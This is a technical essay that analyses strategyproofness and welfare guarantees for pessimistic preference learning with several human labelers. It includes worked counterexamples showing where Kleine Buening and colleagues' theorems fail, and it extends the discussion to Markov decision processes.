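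Which policy counts as cautious also depends on how the developer codes the features. Suppose the feature is 1 if the health assistant advises seeing a doctor and 0 if it does not, and the medians again run from −0.05 to 0.25. Never advising is worth exactly 0, while always advising could be worth −0.05, so the learner never advises. If the developer instead codes advice as 0 and its absence as 1, the same labeler answers give medians from −0.25 to 0.05. Always advising is now worth exactly 0, while never advising could be worth −0.25, so the learner always advises. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the developer has to decide which policy is the safe default.

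### Computing the policy

With a single labeler, the worst case has a formula:

$$\min_{\theta\in C}\theta\cdot z = \hat\theta\cdot z - f\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

With several labelers and several features, the minimum is much harder to find. A different labeler may supply the median on each feature, and changing one labeler's parameter within the ellipsoid changes that labeler's values on several features at once. If the learner fixes the order of the labelers on every feature, the remaining problem is convex. But with 10 labelers and 20 features, there are $10^{20}$ ways just to choose which labeler supplies each median. A faster method may exist, but Kleine Buening and colleagues define the minimum without giving a procedure for computing it.

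The final maximisation is easier because the worst-case value is a concave function of *z*. A learner that could compute this value could maximise it over a box with standard methods.

The work of Kleine Buening and colleagues is purely theoretical, and no public implementation of their algorithm appears to exist. Nobody seems to have measured how much labelers could gain by misreporting under it, or how cautious its policies are on real data. Payment schemes have been tested more. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun et al., 2025) supports its scheme with experiments on language model training. That scheme, too, is only approximately strategyproof when its inputs contain errors.

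### Why a labeler can still gain

Suppose the three estimates equal the labelers' true weights. Labeler 2 likes the feature slightly but gets nothing from *z* = 0. Labeler 2 can answer as if the weight were 0.5, picking the answer with more of the feature about 622 times in 1,000 instead of 525. The possible medians then run from 0.15 to 0.45, all above zero, so the learner picks *z* = 1 and labeler 2 gains 0.1. Labeler 1 gains 0.3 and labeler 3 loses 0.4.

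The definition of strategyproofness averages over the noise in labeler 2's answers. About a fifth of the time, honest answers give an estimate above 0.15, which is enough for *z* = 1. The expected gain from lying is therefore about 0.08.

With one feature, we can bound the gain directly. Let *r* be the radius, which a labeler cannot change because it depends on the pairs, not the answers. Suppose labeler *i*'s true weight $\theta$ is positive and the interval from honest answers contains it, so the interval's upper end is also positive. The learner picks *z* = −1 only if the median of the upper ends is negative. If the median is negative even though labeler *i*'s upper end is positive, no other report from labeler *i* could change that.

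If the lower end of labeler *i*'s interval is also positive, exaggerating does not affect the policy, because it cannot change the sign of the median of the lower ends.

In the remaining case, the lower end is zero or negative. Exaggerating may then change the policy from 0 to 1, in which case the labeler gains $\theta$. The interval is 2*r* wide and contains both $\theta$ and zero, so $\theta$ is at most 2*r*. If the estimate is exactly right, as in the example, $\theta$ is at most *r*. A labeler can therefore gain only when their preference is too weak for its direction to be clear from the data. The same reasoning applies to negative weights.

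The interval misses the true weight with probability at most $\delta$, and in that case the labeler can gain at most $2|\theta|$. The labeler's expected gain is therefore at most $2r + 2\delta|\theta|$, whatever the other labelers report.

Most of the incentive in this example comes from pessimism rather than estimation error. A learner that followed the median of the estimates would pick *z* = 1 unless labeler 2's estimate was negative, which happens about 6 per cent of the time if labeler 2 is honest. With that learner, labeler 2 would gain only about 0.01 by exaggerating. A cautious learner does not pick *z* = 1 whenever the interval includes zero, so labelers with weak preferences have more reason to exaggerate.

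### Theorem 4.1 and uniform coverage

For any number of features, Kleine Buening and colleagues state the following bound as Theorem 4.1. For every labeler *i*, every false parameter and any data from the others, the expected gain from lying is at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sqrt{z_\pi^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

They say that this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, but nothing random remains, because the expectation already averages over labeler *i*'s answers and everything else is fixed. As in the one-feature argument, a correct version would add $\delta$ times the difference between the labeler's best and worst possible utilities.

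The coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures uniform coverage. For a single policy, the square root measures the uncertainty in labeler *i*'s utility from that policy, in units of the radius *f*. The maximum is the value for the policy that the data cover worst.

Suppose labeler *i* mostly compares full explanations that advise seeing a doctor with one-line answers that do not. The two features then nearly always differ in the same direction. If each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then

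$$\Sigma_i = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{2/1.9}\approx 1.03 & \text{for } z=(1,1),\\ \sqrt{2/0.1}\approx 4.47 & \text{for } z=(1,-1).\end{cases}$$

The comparisons give a good estimate of how much the labeler likes the two features together, but a poor estimate of how the labeler would trade one for the other. Estimating the value of (1, −1) as precisely as that of (1, 1) would take 19 times as many comparisons. If each feature ranges from −1 to 1, $\kappa_i$ is 4.47. If each ranges from 0 to 1 instead, the worst-covered policies are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $\kappa_i$ is 2.29.

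Guarantees for pessimistic learning usually depend only on how well the data cover the best policy. The learner picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, so the true value of its choice is at least the worst-case value of the best policy. Uncertainty about other policies can make the learner avoid them but not overrate them.

That argument doesn't limit the gain from lying, because other labelers may report anything and a false report may steer the learner to a policy far from the best one. The proof that limits this gain requires good coverage of the policy the learner would pick if it knew labeler *i*'s parameter exactly. That policy depends on the other reports, so Kleine Buening and colleagues use the worst coverage over all policies instead, which they call arguably coarse.

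The coefficient depends only on the pairs, so the developer can influence it but labelers cannot. The developer could reduce the correlation by adding pairs that compare a full explanation without the advice to a one-line answer with it. If no pair tests some combination of features, the matrix has no inverse. Kleine Buening and colleagues then add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the matrix invertible but provides no information about the missing combination.

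The bound grows with the number of features even when the pairs are ideal. If the features are uncorrelated, have variance 1 and range from −1 to 1, then $\kappa_i = \sqrt d$, and the bound is roughly $d/\sqrt n$ times the constant. With 20 features and 1,000 comparisons per labeler, $d/\sqrt n$ is 0.63. With 1,000 features, each labeler would have to answer a million comparisons to bring it down to 1.

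### Where the proof fails

In the March 2025 version of the paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues begin the proof by arguing that labeler *i* can do no better than the policy the learner would choose if it knew $\theta_i^*$ exactly. They then bound how much labeler *i* loses because the learner has only an estimate.

The second part contains an invalid step. The chosen policy is defined as the one with the best worst case over the set of medians, but Kleine Buening and colleagues write that, by definition, it has the best worst case over labeler *i*'s confidence set. The two are different unless there is only one labeler. The inequality they need still holds with one feature, as the direct argument shows, but it can fail with two.

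The first part also fails with two features, so the theorem does too. An ellipsoid links the features even when the achievable policies form a box, contrary to Kleine Buening and colleagues' argument that the box condition lets labelers treat each feature separately. Suppose a single labeler has an estimate of (0.5, −0.1), the covariance matrix above and a radius of 0.1. The cautious policy is then about (1, 0.7). The learner raises the second feature, although its estimated weight is negative, because this cancels much of the uncertainty about the first. A labeler's report on one feature can therefore affect what the learner does with another.

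A labeler can exploit this when there are three labelers and each feature can take any value from −1 to 1. Suppose the learner knows almost exactly that labeler 1 has parameter (1, 0.1) and labeler 3 has (−1, −1). Labeler 2 has answered thousands of comparisons in which both features rise or fall together, but only a few that trade one against the other. The learner therefore knows that labeler 2's weights add up to 0.2, but they could be (0.1 + *u*, 0.1 − *u*) for any *u* from −0.5 to 0.5.

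If labeler 1 is honest, the median on the first feature is labeler 2's weight. On the second, it is labeler 2's weight or 0.1, whichever is smaller. The possible medians include

$$(-0.4,\ 0.1), \qquad (0.1,\ 0.1), \qquad (0.6,\ -0.4).$$

Twice the first vector plus twice the second plus the third is zero, so every policy other than *z* = (0, 0) has a negative value under at least one of the three. The learner therefore picks (0, 0), and labeler 1 gets zero reward.

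Now suppose labeler 1 reports (1, 1), exaggerating only the weight on the second feature. The median on each feature is now labeler 2's weight, and those two weights always add up to 0.2. The policy *z* = (1, 1) is therefore worth 0.2 under every possible median, and every other policy has a lower worst-case value. The learner picks *z* = (1, 1), which is worth 1.1 to labeler 1.

Theorem 4.1 would make this gain almost impossible, because its bound depends only on labeler 1's data, of which the learner has plenty. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues qualify the claim with "appropriate policy coverage assumptions", but better coverage of labeler 2 does not restore the bound. Suppose labeler 2 answers 10,000 times as many comparisons in the same proportions, so that *u* ranges only from −0.005 to 0.005. If labeler 2's weights are (0.001, 0.001) and labeler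 1's are (1, 0.001), the calculation is the same at a hundredth of the scale, and labeler 1 still gains about 1 from the same lie.

The step about labeler *i*'s own worst case can fail with the same numbers. With the original *u*, suppose labeler 1's true weights are (1, 1), but the data leave the second weight anywhere between 0.1 and 1.9. If the learner knew the weights exactly, it would pick *z* = (1, 1), which is worth at least 1.1 to labeler 1 at every plausible weight. Because the second weight could be as low as 0.1, the learner instead picks (0, 0), which is worth 0, while the proof requires its choice to be worth at least 1.1.

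### Separate intervals for each feature

The developer can repair the guarantee by replacing each ellipsoid with the smallest box that contains it. Labeler *i*'s weight on feature *j* then has its own interval, with half-width

$$r_{i,j} = f\sqrt{(\Sigma_i^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

The possible medians now form a box too, so the worst-case value is a sum with one term per feature. If the achievable policies also form a box, the learner can choose each feature separately, and the one-feature argument applies to each. When the intervals contain the true weights, labeler *i* can gain at most $2\sum_j r_{i,j}$ by lying. In the example, labeler 2's weight on each feature could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6, so the learner picks (0, 0) whether or not labeler 1 exaggerates.

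This change also removes the computational problem. The learner only has to sort the lower ends and the upper ends on each feature, which takes almost no time even with thousands of labelers.

The drawback is that the learner can no longer use the fact that labeler 2's two weights add up to 0.2, so it cannot establish that (1, 1) is safe. The new bound is also weaker when there are many features. With 100 uncorrelated features of variance 1, the half-widths add up to 100*f*, while $\kappa_i f$ would be only 10*f*. With the two correlated features above, the difference is slight, at 4.59*f* against 4.47*f*.

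The developer could also abandon pessimism and follow the signs of the median estimates. This also treats each feature separately, and the same bound of $2\sum_j r_{i,j}$ applies. But the learner would push a feature all the way to one end even if the labelers' data contained almost no information about it.

### Less coverage for an equilibrium

A developer might settle for an equilibrium, in which no labeler gains much by lying as long as everyone else is honest. In Remark A.5, Kleine Buening and colleagues say that this requires less data. Labeler *i*'s comparisons would only have to cover the policy that the algorithm returns when everyone is honest, rather than all policies. In the correlated example, if that policy is (1, 1), the coefficient falls from 4.47 to 1.03.

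The paper gives no proof of the remark, and the one-feature example contradicts it. With honest answers the learner picks *z* = 0, whose coefficient is 0, so the remark would rule out any gain from misreporting. Yet labeler 2 gains 0.1 by misreporting while the others are honest. The remark should instead use the coefficient of the policy that the learner would pick if it knew labeler 2's weight exactly and the others were honest. Here that policy is *z* = 1, with a coefficient of 1.

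With that correction, the idea holds for one feature, and it could save a developer many comparisons if honest reports always led to policies of a similar kind. With several features and ellipsoids, it fails for the same reason the theorem does. In the three-labeler example, labeler 1 gains 1.1 by exaggerating even if labelers 2 and 3 are both honest.

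## Moving from one-step problems to Markov decision processes

For problems with several steps, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same algorithm with different inputs. Labelers compare trajectories instead of single actions, and the learner has to account for the states that its policy leads to. The estimation works the same way, apart from a few corrections. But the box condition is much harder to meet, because an action can now determine which features are available later.

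### Comparing trajectories

For each pair of trajectories, the learner records the difference between their summed features:

$$x = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[\phi(s_h,a_h)-\phi(\bar s_h,\bar a_h)\big].$$

Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the labeler picks the first trajectory with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. Suppose one conversation with the health assistant contains three full explanations and one piece of advice to see a doctor, and the other contains one explanation and no advice. The difference in counts is then $x = (2, 1)$. For a labeler with $\theta = (2,-1)$, the reward gap between the conversations is 3, so the labeler picks the first about 95 times in 100. This choice doesn't show which turn made the difference.

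*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences in total reward. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's total changes neither the labelers' answers nor the best policy. The learner therefore can't estimate the weight of a feature whose total is the same in every trajectory, such as a greeting that appears exactly once per conversation, but it doesn't need that weight to find the best policy.

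Shorter extracts would make it easier to tell which step a labeler liked, but they are harder to interpret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites Knox and colleagues' finding that differences in regret predict people's choices between extracts better than differences in summed reward do. Regret measures how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. An extract with little reward may have low regret because it ends in a promising position. In a deterministic environment, the two measures agree on whole episodes that start in the same state, because no future reward remains after the last step.

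A labeler who judges part of a trajectory also has to guess what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a labeler with mistaken beliefs about the agent's abilities prefers a risky action to a safe one. The labeler is honest, but a learning algorithm that ignores beliefs would infer that they value the risky action itself.

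### From starting states to occupancies

Because a policy in an MDP affects which states occur, Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the context distribution $\rho$ with the state occupancy, the share of steps that a policy spends in each state:

$$q_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Pr(s_h = s\mid \rho,\pi).$$

The feature expectation is then

$$z_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\pi}[\phi(s,\pi(s))] = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s_h,\pi_h(s_h))\big].$$

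The two expressions agree if the policy always acts the same way in a given state. A policy that acts differently at different steps needs the second expression, or a state that includes the step number.

The notation in the March 2025 version of the paper drops two factors. The first is *H*, the number of steps in an episode. The paper defines a labeler's utility as the total reward over an episode, $H\,\theta\cdot z_\pi$, but later writes it as the average per step, $\theta\cdot z_\pi$. The same policy maximizes both, but a labeler who gains 0.1 per step by lying gains 1 over ten steps, so a bound on the average has to be multiplied by *H* to bound the total.

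The other missing factor is 1/*n* in the covariance matrix. For bandits, $\Sigma_i$ is the average of $x x^\top$ over a labeler's comparisons, but for MDPs the paper defines it as the sum. With the sum, four times as many comparisons would cut the bound on the gain to a quarter, even though the estimation error only halves. Using the average fixes this and makes the definition match the bandit one when *H* = 1.

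### Theorem 5.1

Assumption 3 is the box condition applied to these new feature expectations. Under this assumption, Theorem 5.1 states that labeler *i*'s expected gain from lying is at most

$$\text{const}\cdot\nu_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \nu_i=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi}.$$

With the factors above restored, this bounds the gain per step. The coefficient $\nu_i$ measures uniform coverage, as $\kappa_i$ did for bandits.

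Kleine Buening and colleagues do not write out the proof for MDPs, which they describe as almost identical to the bandit proof. States enter the bandit proof only through $z_\pi$, so replacing $\rho$ with $q_\pi$ adds no new difficulty but leaves the existing one in place. Since a contextual bandit is an MDP with *H* = 1, the three-labeler example that contradicts Theorem 4.1 also contradicts Theorem 5.1. Using a separate confidence interval for each weight repairs both theorems, provided the achievable policies form a box.

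The coefficient depends on how the differences between trajectories add up. Suppose there is one feature, an episode has ten steps, and the learner estimates the total reward of the policy with *z* = 1. The uncertainty in that total, in units of the confidence radius, is $10/\sqrt{\Sigma_i}$.

| How the two trajectories in each pair differ | $\Sigma_i$ | Uncertainty in the total |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 at every step, always in the same direction | 100 | 1 |
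| By 1 at every step, in a random direction each time | 10 | 3.2 |
| By 1 at a single step | 1 | 10 |

By this measure, pairs that differ consistently throughout are the most informative.

A feature with the same total in every trajectory makes $\nu_i$ infinite, even though it affects no decision. The developer can drop the feature or measure every policy relative to a reference policy, which cancels the constant total. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses the relative measure for a single reward function.

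### When one action rules out another feature

In a bandit, the achievable set is a box if and only if the features available in each context form a box. That test does not work for an MDP. Suppose the health assistant has two turns and uses the first to ask one of two questions. If it asks what the user wants to understand, it can then explain the condition, which gives one unit of feature 1. If it asks where the user lives, it can then recommend a nearby clinic, which gives one unit of feature 2. The questions themselves have no features.

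Each state passes the bandit test. The opening state offers only the point (0, 0), and each later state offers a segment along one axis. But the assistant can visit only one of the later states, so over the episode it can reach only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and mixtures of these. These points form a triangle that leaves out the corner (1, 1).

Let the labelers' parameters be (1, 0.8), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.9). The median is (0.6, 0.8), so the learner asks where the user lives and recommends a clinic. If labeler 1 reports (1, 0), the median becomes (0.6, 0.2), and the learner explains the condition instead.

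| Total over the two turns | Recommend a clinic (honest outcome) | Explain the condition (after the lie) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Labeler 1 gains 0.2, or 0.1 per turn. The lie also raises the group's average, but labeler 3 loses 0.3. Any reported weight below 0.6 on feature 2 is enough to produce labeler 1's gain. As in the one-step example, more comparisons would not remove it.

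The problem disappears if the opening question has no effect. If users end up on each topic half the time regardless of the question, the assistant can set each feature independently anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the achievable set is a square. If users stay on the topic of the question with probability 0.75, the achievable set has five corners but still lacks the point where both features are at their maximum, and labeler 1 gains 0.1 by lying.

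### A small effect on the next state

In that example, the gain shrinks as the assistant's control over the next state weakens, but this does not hold in general. Suppose the assistant can advise seeing a doctor only in the first turn and can give a full explanation only if the user asks a follow-up question. Half of users ask one without the advice, and 40 per cent do with it. The best achievable values are 0.5 for explanation and 1 for advice, but the assistant can't reach both together. The closest it can get is (0.4, 1).

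Labeler 1 has parameter (1, 5), labeler 2 has (0.2, 0.05) and labeler 3 has (2, 0.05). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 0.05). At those weights, leaving out the advice is worth 0.5 and giving it is worth 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so the learner leaves it out and labeler 1 gets 0.5.

Labeler 1 can't raise the median weight on advice, which stays at 0.05 for any report above 0.05. But they can lower the median weight on explanation by claiming not to care about it. If labeler 1 reports (0, 5), the median becomes (0.2, 0.05). Leaving out the advice is now worth 0.1 and giving it is worth 0.13, so the learner gives it and labeler 1 gets 5.4.

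An effect of ten percentage points on the next state thus lets labeler 1 gain almost as much as any policy change could give them. In a bandit, a rare violation of the box condition allows only a small gain. But here the learner weighs the advice against its effect on the next turn, so the weight on explanation affects the decision about advice.

### Conditions that guarantee a box

When $\Pi$ contains every stochastic policy, the achievable set is convex, so it is a box if the learner can reach every corner. Each corner assigns a plus or minus sign to every feature, and the learner can reach it if a single policy maximises all the features with a plus sign and minimises all those with a minus sign. In the example with the two questions, no policy maximises both features, so the achievable set is not a box.

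The condition holds if actions don't affect transitions and the features available in every state form a box. All policies then have the same state occupancy, and each state at each step works like one context in a bandit. An assistant that answers a queue of unrelated questions and a controller that responds to the weather both fit this description.

Another sufficient condition is that the environment consists of independent subsystems, each of which controls one feature. For example, a building's heating system might set the temperature in each room, with one feature per room. If a room's next temperature depends only on its current temperature and its own heater, the learner can choose the best policy for each room separately and run them together. The condition still holds if the weather affects every room at once, because each feature's average depends only on what happens in its own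 room. A limit on the building's total power would link the rooms and could break the condition.

Many environments have parts that are only partly independent. Wang and Zhou study this case, called factored dynamics, where the next value of each part depends on a limited set of other parts, called its parents. Smaller parent sets make the environment easier to learn. The box condition requires more than small parent sets, because two features that depend on the same part may constrain each other.

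Neither of the two conditions is necessary. In an earlier example, the health assistant has two turns, can explain and advise in either, and loses the user as soon as it gives the advice. The advice therefore affects the next state, but the assistant can still maximize both features by explaining in both turns and saving the advice for the last. It can also reach the other three corners, so the achievable set is a box.

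With a small change to the user's behaviour, the assistant can no longer maximise explanation and advice together. Suppose a tenth of users leave after the first turn even without the advice. To maximise advice, the assistant has to give it at once, which yields averages of 0.5 for explanation and 0.5 for advice. To maximise explanation, it has to wait, which yields at most 0.95 for explanation and 0.45 for advice.

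### Tokens, responses and conversations

A language model that writes one token at a time fits the definition of an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The developer can also treat the whole response as a single action, which turns the problem back into a contextual bandit.

The two descriptions allow the same behaviour, because any way of choosing among whole responses can be reproduced by choosing each token with its probability given the text so far. If a response's features are the sums of its tokens' features, the achievable totals are also the same. Every token changes the next state, so the token-level description meets neither sufficient condition, but this doesn't show that the box condition fails. The developer still has to check whether each prompt has responses for every combination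 of high and low features.

Length limits are one obstacle. If a response can have at most 200 tokens, and one feature counts tokens of explanation while another counts tokens of safety warnings, the achievable set is a triangle. Features that describe the whole response, such as whether it is formal and whether it mentions a doctor, are easier to combine.

The developer can't treat a conversation with several turns as one action, because the model doesn't choose the user's replies. The transitions include how people respond to what the model writes, and the developer has to know or estimate those responses.

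### The cost of a long horizon

The confidence radius contains a factor of $1/\gamma$, which Kleine Buening and colleagues give for MDPs as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}=2+e^{-HLB}+e^{HLB}.$$

This is the one-step factor with *HLB* in place of *LB*, so it grows exponentially with the horizon, although the theorem hides it in a constant. The number of comparisons needed to keep the same guaranteed radius grows with its square. For *LB* = 1:

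| Horizon *H* | $1/\gamma$ | Comparisons needed, relative to *H* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 150 | about 870 |
| 10 | 22,000 | about 19 million |

Longer trajectories also tend to differ more in their features, which makes $\Sigma_i$ larger. This can reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of at most $H^2$, or 100 for ten steps. The formula may even understate the growth, because two feature vectors of length *L* can be 2*L* apart. The reward gap between two trajectories can therefore reach 2*HLB*, and a worst-case bound would need 2*HLB* in the exponent.

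The cause is the same as in the one-step case. At a gap of 10, a labeler picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether the gap is 10 or 12 even from thousands of answers. The pairs that differ consistently throughout give the largest $\Sigma_i$, and they are also the most likely to have gaps this large.

In a box, however, the learner needs only the sign of each median weight, and large gaps make the signs easy to determine. Suppose a labeler has a weight of 1 on a single feature and answers 1,000 comparisons in which the totals differ by 10. The labeler will probably pick the trajectory with more of the feature every time, which makes it clear that the weight is positive. Yet with three labelers, $\delta$ = 0.05 and the unknown constant set to 1, the formula gives an interval that extends more than 150 on either side of the estimate. That interval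 contains zero, so a learner that relied on it would treat the sign as unknown. A confidence set that kept only parameters with a likelihood close to the maximum would easily exclude zero.

The factor of 22,000 is also a worst case over all possible pairs. If the developer chooses pairs whose total rewards differ by at most 1 under every plausible parameter, the factor is about 5 at any horizon. Pairs of trajectories that differ in only a few steps would meet this condition, but they would also make $\Sigma_i$ smaller.

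### What rescaling repairs

Changing the units of the features does not help. If the developer divides every feature by *H*, the weights have to be *H* times as large to produce the same answers, and *HLB* stays the same.

The exponential growth with *H* disappears if the total reward stays within fixed limits however long the episode is. Wang and Zhou assume that it lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. For the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, their counterpart to $1/\gamma$ is the formula above with $R_{\max}$ in place of *HLB*. Their sample size grows with the square of this quantity, so it is still exponential in $R_{\max}$.

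This assumption about how people answer is plausible for labelers who judge a long conversation by its overall quality, but false for those who react to every turn as strongly as they would to a single response. For a language model, a limit on the difference between whole responses is more reasonable than a limit per token. With *LB* = 1 per token, a 500-token response would give a factor of about $e^{500}$, but labelers don't become that much more certain about longer texts.

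Even when the assumption holds, long episodes need more data. If ten steps share a total reward of 1, changing one of them may change the total by only 0.1. A labeler then picks the better trajectory 52.5 per cent of the time. Distinguishing this from chance by two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons, against about 19 for a difference of 1. The number of comparisons needed to detect the effect of one step therefore grows roughly with $H^2$.

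### Known and learned transitions

The learner has to calculate $z_\pi$ for each policy it considers. A sample of contexts is enough to do this in a bandit, but in an MDP the learner has to predict which states a policy would visit, even if nobody has tried that policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues write their algorithm in terms of $q_\pi$ and don't discuss how to estimate it. Their guarantee is therefore better suited to settings where the developer knows the transitions, such as token generation or a simulator, than to those where the developer has to learn them from data.

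Research on offline preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of compared trajectories, treats unknown transitions as a separate problem. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) begins with known transitions, then adds a step for unknown ones and a second coverage coefficient. This coefficient compares a transition model's error on the states and actions of a target policy with its error on the data. It can't exceed the largest ratio between how often the policy and the data visit the same state and action. If the policy visits a state and action at some step in half of all episodes, but only 1 per cent of the recorded trajectories do, the ratio for that pair is 50.

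*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that coverage of rewards can be much worse when preferences depend on whole trajectories. If the data come from choosing between two actions by coin toss at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions appears once in 1,024 trajectories on average. Linear rewards avoid this problem because the comparisons only have to cover the *d* features, which may appear in many different sequences.

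Better preference data can't make up for a poor transition model. According to *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the number of preferences needed grows as $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss the developer will accept and $\epsilon_T$ is the loss that remains because of the transition data. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, raising $\epsilon_T$ from 0 to 0.08 multiplies the number by 25, and if $\epsilon_T$ reaches 0.1, no number of preferences is enough.

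Wang and Zhou describe their algorithm as the first for this problem that has a guarantee, runs in practice and needs neither known transitions nor data on every policy. It searches for the reward and transition models that make the current policy look worst relative to the reference, and penalizes departures from the models that fit the data best. On eight simulated robot tasks with real human feedback, it performed about as well as the leading methods. The data only have to cover the policy the developer wants to match, but the bound also depends on how well they cover the policies the algorithm produces during training, which the developer can't check in advance.

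These guarantees apply to a single reward function and honest answers. Theorem 5.1 requires coverage of all policies, and a learned transition model must meet the same requirement. Suppose the learner knows every report exactly and the achievable set under its model is a box. Honesty is then optimal under the model, so a labeler can gain from lying only because of the model's errors. That gain is at most twice the model's largest error in estimating the labeler's utility from any policy.

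That error grows with the horizon $H$. If the predicted next-state probabilities are off by at most $\eta$ in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states), the error in the state distribution at step $h$ is at most $(h-1)\eta$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the average reward per step is off by at most $(H-1)\eta$, and a labeler can gain at most $2(H-1)\eta$ per step. For ten steps and $\eta = 0.01$, the limit on the gain is 0.18 per step.

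However, a learned model may not have a box even if the real environment does. In the earlier example of the assistant that can advise only in the first turn, suppose the advice really has no effect, and 45 per cent of users ask a follow-up question either way. The developer estimates the two rates separately, from 100 conversations with the advice and 100 without it. If the estimated rate is between 5 and 25 percentage points lower with the advice, labeler 1's lie works as before and gains them 5. A difference in that range arises by chance about a quarter of the time.

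A developer who knows that an action has no effect on the next state can avoid this by estimating a single rate for both cases. Pessimism about transitions would not solve the problem, because the learner would have to choose one worst-case transition model for all the features. This choice could again make the policy on one feature depend on the weights of the others.

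## How much welfare the median gives up

Even when every labeler is honest, taking a median can leave the group worse off than averaging would, because the median ignores how strongly labelers feel. Estimation errors and the learner's caution cost more welfare on top of that. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the total loss in Theorem 4.2. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest social welfare, $z^*$ its feature expectation and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the algorithm returns. If all labelers answer honestly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

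$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\text{const}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;\text{const}\cdot k\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\sqrt{z^{*\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z^*}.$$

The first term is the welfare lost by using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as the number of labelers *k* grows. The second is the loss from estimating rewards from *n* comparisons per labeler. Theorem 5.2 gives the same bound for Markov decision processes, with $z^*$ averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Both theorems bound the loss per step, so the loss over an episode can be *H* times as large.

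The last square root measures how well a labeler's comparisons cover the best policy, $\pi^*$. This bound requires good coverage only of $\pi^*$, while the bound on lying required it for every policy. The proof doesn't use the box condition, which affects whether labelers have a reason to be honest but not what the learner achieves with honest answers.

### Where the two terms come from

Write $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ and $\theta_{\text{med}}$ for the mean and the coordinate-wise median of the true parameters, $\hat z$ for the feature expectation of $\hat\pi$, and $\mathscr C$ for the set of medians that the confidence sets allow. Kleine Buening and colleagues split the loss into several pieces, two of which cancel. What remains is

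$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi)\;\le\;(\theta_{\text{avg}}-\theta_{\text{med}})\cdot(z^*-\hat z)\;+\;\max_{\theta\in\mathscr C}\,(\theta_{\text{med}}-\theta)\cdot z^*.$$

The first part corrects for valuing both policies at the median instead of the mean. The second is the most that the learner's pessimistic estimate can undervalue $\pi^*$. Because the estimate is pessimistic, uncertainty about $\hat\pi$ adds nothing as long as the confidence sets contain the true parameters.

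Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the first part by the distance between mean and median times the length of the feature expectation. If each of *d* features runs from −1 to 1, that length is $\sqrt d$ when every coordinate is −1 or 1, so the first term grows like $d/\sqrt k$. The theorem's constant includes the extra $\sqrt d$.

With one labeler, the mean and the median are the same, so the first part is zero. Corollary 4.5 then gives a loss of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the coverage of the best policy, which is the usual guarantee for pessimistic learning. Zhu and colleagues had shown that a policy trained on the maximum likelihood estimate alone can fail in cases where a pessimistic policy does better.

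Kleine Buening and colleagues add in Remark 4.4 that no algorithm can improve on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case. To see why, suppose a labeler's weight on a single feature is either 0.05 or −0.05. After 1,000 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 on the feature, even the best guess at the sign is wrong about 21 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess lowers welfare by 0.1. With 4,000 comparisons, weights of 0.025 and −0.025 are just as hard to tell apart, but a wrong guess lowers welfare by half as much.

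That reasoning applies to a single labeler. When many labelers answer honestly, averaging their estimates partly cancels their errors. For weights near zero, one estimate from 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.063, and averaging 100 such estimates reduces it to about 0.006. A learner that averages can therefore improve on the rate in the remark.

### Skewed populations

The first term of Theorem 4.2 depends on a lemma that the mean and median of *k* independently drawn parameters are usually within about $\sqrt{d/k}$ of each other. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that few labelers have a weight far above the population mean, so it is unlikely that more than half of a sample would. But in a skewed population, more than half of the labelers can have a weight far above the mean.

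Suppose 60 per cent of labelers have a weight of 0.1 on a feature *z* that runs from −1 to 1, and the other 40 per cent have a weight of −1. The mean weight is −0.34, but in any large sample the median is 0.1, so the learner picks *z* = 1 and average welfare is −0.34. Picking *z* = −1 would give 0.34. As the number of labelers grows, the loss stays at 0.68 while the bound in the theorem falls to zero.

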